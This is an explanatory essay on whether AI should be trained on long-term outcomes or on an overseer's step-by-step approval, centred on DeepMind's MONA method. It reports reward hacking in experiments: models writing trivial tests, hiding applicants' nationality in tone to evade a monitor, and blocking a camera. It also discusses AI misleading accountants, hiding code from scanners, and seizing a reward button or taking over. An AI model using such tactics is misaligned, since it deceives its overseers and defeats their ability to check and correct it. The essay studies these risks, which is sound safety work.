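Most developers who predict, simulate or backdate an outcome would train on the real one if it came sooner. Some AI safety researchers think developers shouldn't do so even then. A model rewarded for a distant result can earn the reward by interfering with how people measure that result, and a long task gives it many chances to do so unnoticed. These researchers would reward each step according to an overseer's opinion of it and ignore the eventual outcome.

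### The case for real consequences

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who introduced temporal-difference learning, take the opposite view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI systems to learn less from human writing and more from acting in the world over long periods. The rewards would be grounded, meaning they come from an action's consequences. A developer might score a health assistant on its user's sleep and resting heart rate over several months. Human opinions also count if they come after the event, as when someone eats a cake and says how it tasted.

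Silver and Sutton object that approval limits what a model can learn. If an expert scores each action before seeing its results, the model never gets credit for an action that is better than the expert realizes. The standard example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and realized how good it was only after the game. AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because its reward came from winning.

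There is no rule for deciding whether someone has had a healthy year, as there is for deciding who has won a game of Go. Even a low resting heart rate can be a sign of either fitness or illness. Silver and Sutton suggest using users' feedback to adjust which measurements count towards the reward, so that people can correct a bad reward as its effects appear. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, isn't reassured by this, and has invited anyone to write down a reward meant to support human well-being, promising to explain how an AI could exploit it.

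### A billion dollars and a year's wait

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that rewarding AI for distant results could be very profitable. He said so in a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), an essay on whether AI could take over the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

Carlsmith argued that companies need good ways to evaluate AI work in many fields, so economic pressure would help produce them. Training on eventual results, such as whether a business strategy made money, would avoid the need to evaluate the work in advance, but Carlsmith thought this would be hard. Such results can take a lot of serial time, which is waiting that extra computers can't shorten, and examples are scarce.

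Byrnes replied that people reached the moon without training on earlier moon landings. He then imagined giving an AI a bank account with $100,000 and telling it to make money. If Byrnes can later withdraw $1 billion, he will wait another year and then press a button that gives the AI its reward. During that year, lawyers and accountants will look for law-breaking, and the police or the public may reveal other harms. Byrnes alone decides what counts as "funny business", so the AI should ask him first if it is unsure. He assumes that the AI cares only about the button and can't yet steal it or brainwash him.

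Byrnes's point was that someone with no skill at evaluating business plans could run this arrangement. If it works, companies can automate most of the economy without solving the evaluation problems that Carlsmith expected them to work on. Byrnes isn't recommending it. He expects it to work only until the AI can seize the button, and in July 2026 he published the essay *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*.

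The thought experiment avoids the shortage of data because Byrnes's imaginary AI already wants the reward and can plan for it before the long project begins. In *Reward button alignment*, he compares the button to an addictive drug. After a few presses the AI would want more, and the developer could then offer the next press for a project that takes years. If the developer instead ran the project 10,000 times and trained on the results, the seed capital alone would come to $1 billion, nearly every attempt would probably earn nothing, and the first rewards would arrive years later.

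### Whether short tasks teach a model to seek distant rewards

This assumes that quick rewards can teach a model to work for a distant one. Paul Christiano and another researcher had earlier disagreed about whether they can. The other researcher found it unrealistic to picture an AI seeking high rewards on tasks that last months or years, because extending a task usually changes what it involves. Adding to someone's knowledge in ten minutes means telling them things, but doing so over a year might mean making new discoveries. This researcher expected models to learn a general habit of following instructions from short examples, which developers can supply in large numbers, and to apply it to longer tasks.

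Christiano replied that the same examples could just as well teach a model to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. He also thought the jump in time was modest. Training that works at every scale from a second to a month already covers a factor of 2.6 million, and going from a month to two years adds only a factor of 24. He thought collecting 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans was realistic, but he saw close to a 50% chance that useful long-term consequences would be too expensive for training.

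The jump is larger than the factor of 24 suggests if a two-year task requires different behaviour. Historical plans are also a poor substitute for the model's own attempts, because people made them.

The two also disagreed about what developers could learn after releasing a system. Developers can examine a released system far more carefully than a single training example, and the other researcher imagined thousands of people studying the most powerful systems for years. A model that never trained on those examinations wouldn't have learned to game them. Christiano expected developers to keep whichever training methods produced models that passed, which would favour models good at passing. That selection pressure is weak if each examination takes a year, because picking the best of eight models provides only three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers.

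The disagreement continued in the comments on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025). One commenter pointed out that long tasks were still hard to train on without frequent feedback along the way, and expected them to stay that way. According to that commenter, Ryan Greenblatt thought future systems would probably learn long tasks from little data.

A 2026 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, using a simulated produce wholesaler, gave each side some support. The model learned the wrong lesson from frequent feedback based on daily targets. Training on continued runs of the business helped it keep its commitments but did not clearly raise profit. Because the simulator had no real waiting, the results are better evidence about tasks with many steps than about outcomes that take years.

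### Influencing a verdict that is still to come

Byrnes's extra year gives hidden harms time to surface, but it also favours plans whose harms surface later. Suppose an honest plan has a 20% chance of making the billion dollars and a fraudulent one has a 50% chance. If investigators uncover such frauds at a steady rate, taking two years on average, 61% are still hidden after one year. The fraudulent plan then has a 30% chance of earning the reward, compared with 20% for the honest plan. Waiting two years would cut the fraud's chance to 18%, but a similar fraud that takes five years on average to uncover would still have a 34% chance.

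The AI could also use the waiting period to mislead the accountants. Better monitoring would help, unless the developer trains the AI on what the monitor finds. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI trained to make a profit that discovers it can send people ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code would probably catch this, but an AI that loses reward whenever it is caught may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

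### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Ought proposed building systems that work through reasoning steps people can understand and supervise, instead of training systems end to end on final results. Ought expected this to help first with tasks whose results come too late to train on, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions. It hoped that in the long run this would also prevent disasters caused by powerful systems gaming their measures of success.

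Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training objective called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model in state sᵢ learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(sᵢ, a) + average of Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ × r(sⱼ, aⱼ)

where the sum runs over every later step j, r is the reward for a step and γ is the discount factor. Under MONA, the model maximizes

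rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the reward the action earns immediately, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimization is myopic because no later result can change the reward for this step, but the overseer can think as far ahead as they like when estimating rᴬ, which makes the approval non-myopic.

Rewarding individual steps isn't enough to achieve this, because ordinary training also credits each step with the rewards of later ones. Suppose the car buyer comes back in June and asks the chatbot whether to pay for an inspection. Ordinary training could reward the chatbot for advising against it, because without one, fewer faults would be on record by the following March. Under MONA, a mechanic would read the advice in June and give it a low score, and the chatbot would get no reward for the clean record.

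Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA model has an incentive to influence the current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. MONA therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy, since a single flattering answer can win approval.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used 1,149 programming problems, 649 of them for training. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, with no instruction to check whether they covered the whole problem. This score counted for a tenth as much as the share of tests that the code passed. Some invented scores show the incentives:

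| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Share its code then passes | Total reward | Reward for the first step under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 60% | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.80 | 100% | 1.08 | 0.08 |

In the experiment, ordinary training led models to write correct tests that all had the same answer, because such tests made it trivial to write code that passed. These models earned more reward than the MONA models but did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

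In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Daniel Filan asked Lindner, a member of the MONA team, why a myopic model wouldn't write trivial tests, since they were correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, despite its instructions. The team hadn't tried a scorer that measured only correctness. If trivial and thorough tests get the same approval, MONA removes the incentive to choose trivial ones but gives the model no incentive to avoid them.

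The second experiment tested whether a model would pass hidden information to itself. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality.

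Models with ordinary training made better decisions than was possible without using nationality, yet their penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had learned to signal nationality through tone. For example, one teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary described her as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers made her English and changed nothing else, the summary included a warning about very little disposable income. Changing nationalities in this way greatly reduced these models' scores. It didn't affect MONA models, which scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

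In one version of the experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of the text and signalled it through tone. The hidden signal therefore seems to have come from the reward for correct decisions, combined with the model's existing reluctance to mention nationality. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that training against a monitor teaches models to hide bad behaviour.

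The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent could push one box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole. Without discounting, the second point offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as the researchers intended. The approval it was trained on came from the exact values of a policy that already behaved well, so this result was close to guaranteed.

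### What MONA gives up

MONA lowered the measured reward in these experiments, but the lost reward came from cheating. The researchers had designed all three tasks so that planning further ahead increased reward by enabling cheating. The results therefore can't show how much MONA would reduce performance on a task where a model could learn something useful from distant outcomes.

In a variation on the camera task, the researchers added random errors to the approval. The agent then had to optimize over more steps to do the task well, but a longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without cheating. A developer can set such a horizon by counting real rewards for the next few steps and using approval for everything after that.

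An agent that looks further ahead can earn less reward. Farquhar and colleagues built a short decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

In theory, a MONA model can do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the average reward an expert would go on to collect after it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the MONA model then does at least as well as the expert. At each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it can improve on the expert each time. A real overseer can only estimate these averages, and would probably have given AlphaGo's 37th move a low estimate.

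Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on existing systems, because developers could still find and fix most cheating. They proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. By the time such systems exist, competition might make MONA hard to adopt. Another researcher has suggested that even if long-horizon training improved systems only as much as 50% more computing power would, almost everyone might still use it.

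### Actions that work for reasons nobody understands

Christiano favoured approval partly because he saw no way to train a model on consequences 40 years away. The reward would have to include the overseer's prediction of those consequences. But he thought a cautious overseer would make a model uncompetitive. Suppose an action reliably has good results and nobody can work out why. If the overseer approves only of actions they understand, the model will never take it, while a rival trained on results will.

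A critic asked why the overseer couldn't approve an action based on its track record. Christiano agreed that this kind of reasoning was too useful to give up, but he warned that it brings back the risks of training on results, even if the overseer never sees the result of the particular action they are judging.

The critic gave an example of how this could happen without any AI. Someone protecting a computer network tries many defences and checks them with an imperfect attack detector. One defence happens to stop the detector from registering attacks, so it gets an excellent record and the person uses it more. A mechanic who relied on fault records could similarly start to approve of skipping inspections.

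This is still a weaker influence than a direct reward for the result. A record affects the reward only after the overseer accepts it, so the overseer can first ask why the record looks so good. That protection is lost if the developer replaces the overseer with a program that turns past results into approval scores.

### When approval goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues tried an automatic form of approval on the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the quality of its decision as the approval for the rewritten text. The model in training again cheated by signalling nationality through tone, and the frozen copy responded to the signal. Several existing methods score steps by having a model complete the task and check the answer, which would break MONA's rule in the same way. Showing overseers a simulated outcome, as Liang and colleagues do to reduce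 sycophancy, would also break it.

MONA allows slow and expensive approval. A developer could hold a tournament or commission a research project to judge a single step, as long as nobody uses the actual outcome. A prediction market is riskier because traders on the loan task might notice the hidden signal, predict a high score and bid up the price without telling anyone why. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the cheating.

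A person can also make this mistake alone. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI writing the first paragraph of a book. The overseer pictures the finished book selling well and approves, without realizing that it will be propaganda for AI. That approval rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that a harmful plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and that most such plans look strange from the start. This argument is more convincing when the first step is blocking a camera than when it is writing a persuasive paragraph.

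For some work, a developer may have only people's approval to train on. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle in time, so people can only think and argue about them. Some AI safety research is like this. One reader of his essay pointed out that a person can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work. Developers might then release a dangerous system by mistake.

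Waiting a year for the result wouldn't solve this problem. As Carlsmith put it when summarizing Byrnes's position, once an AI has taken over, nobody can give it a negative reward for doing so.
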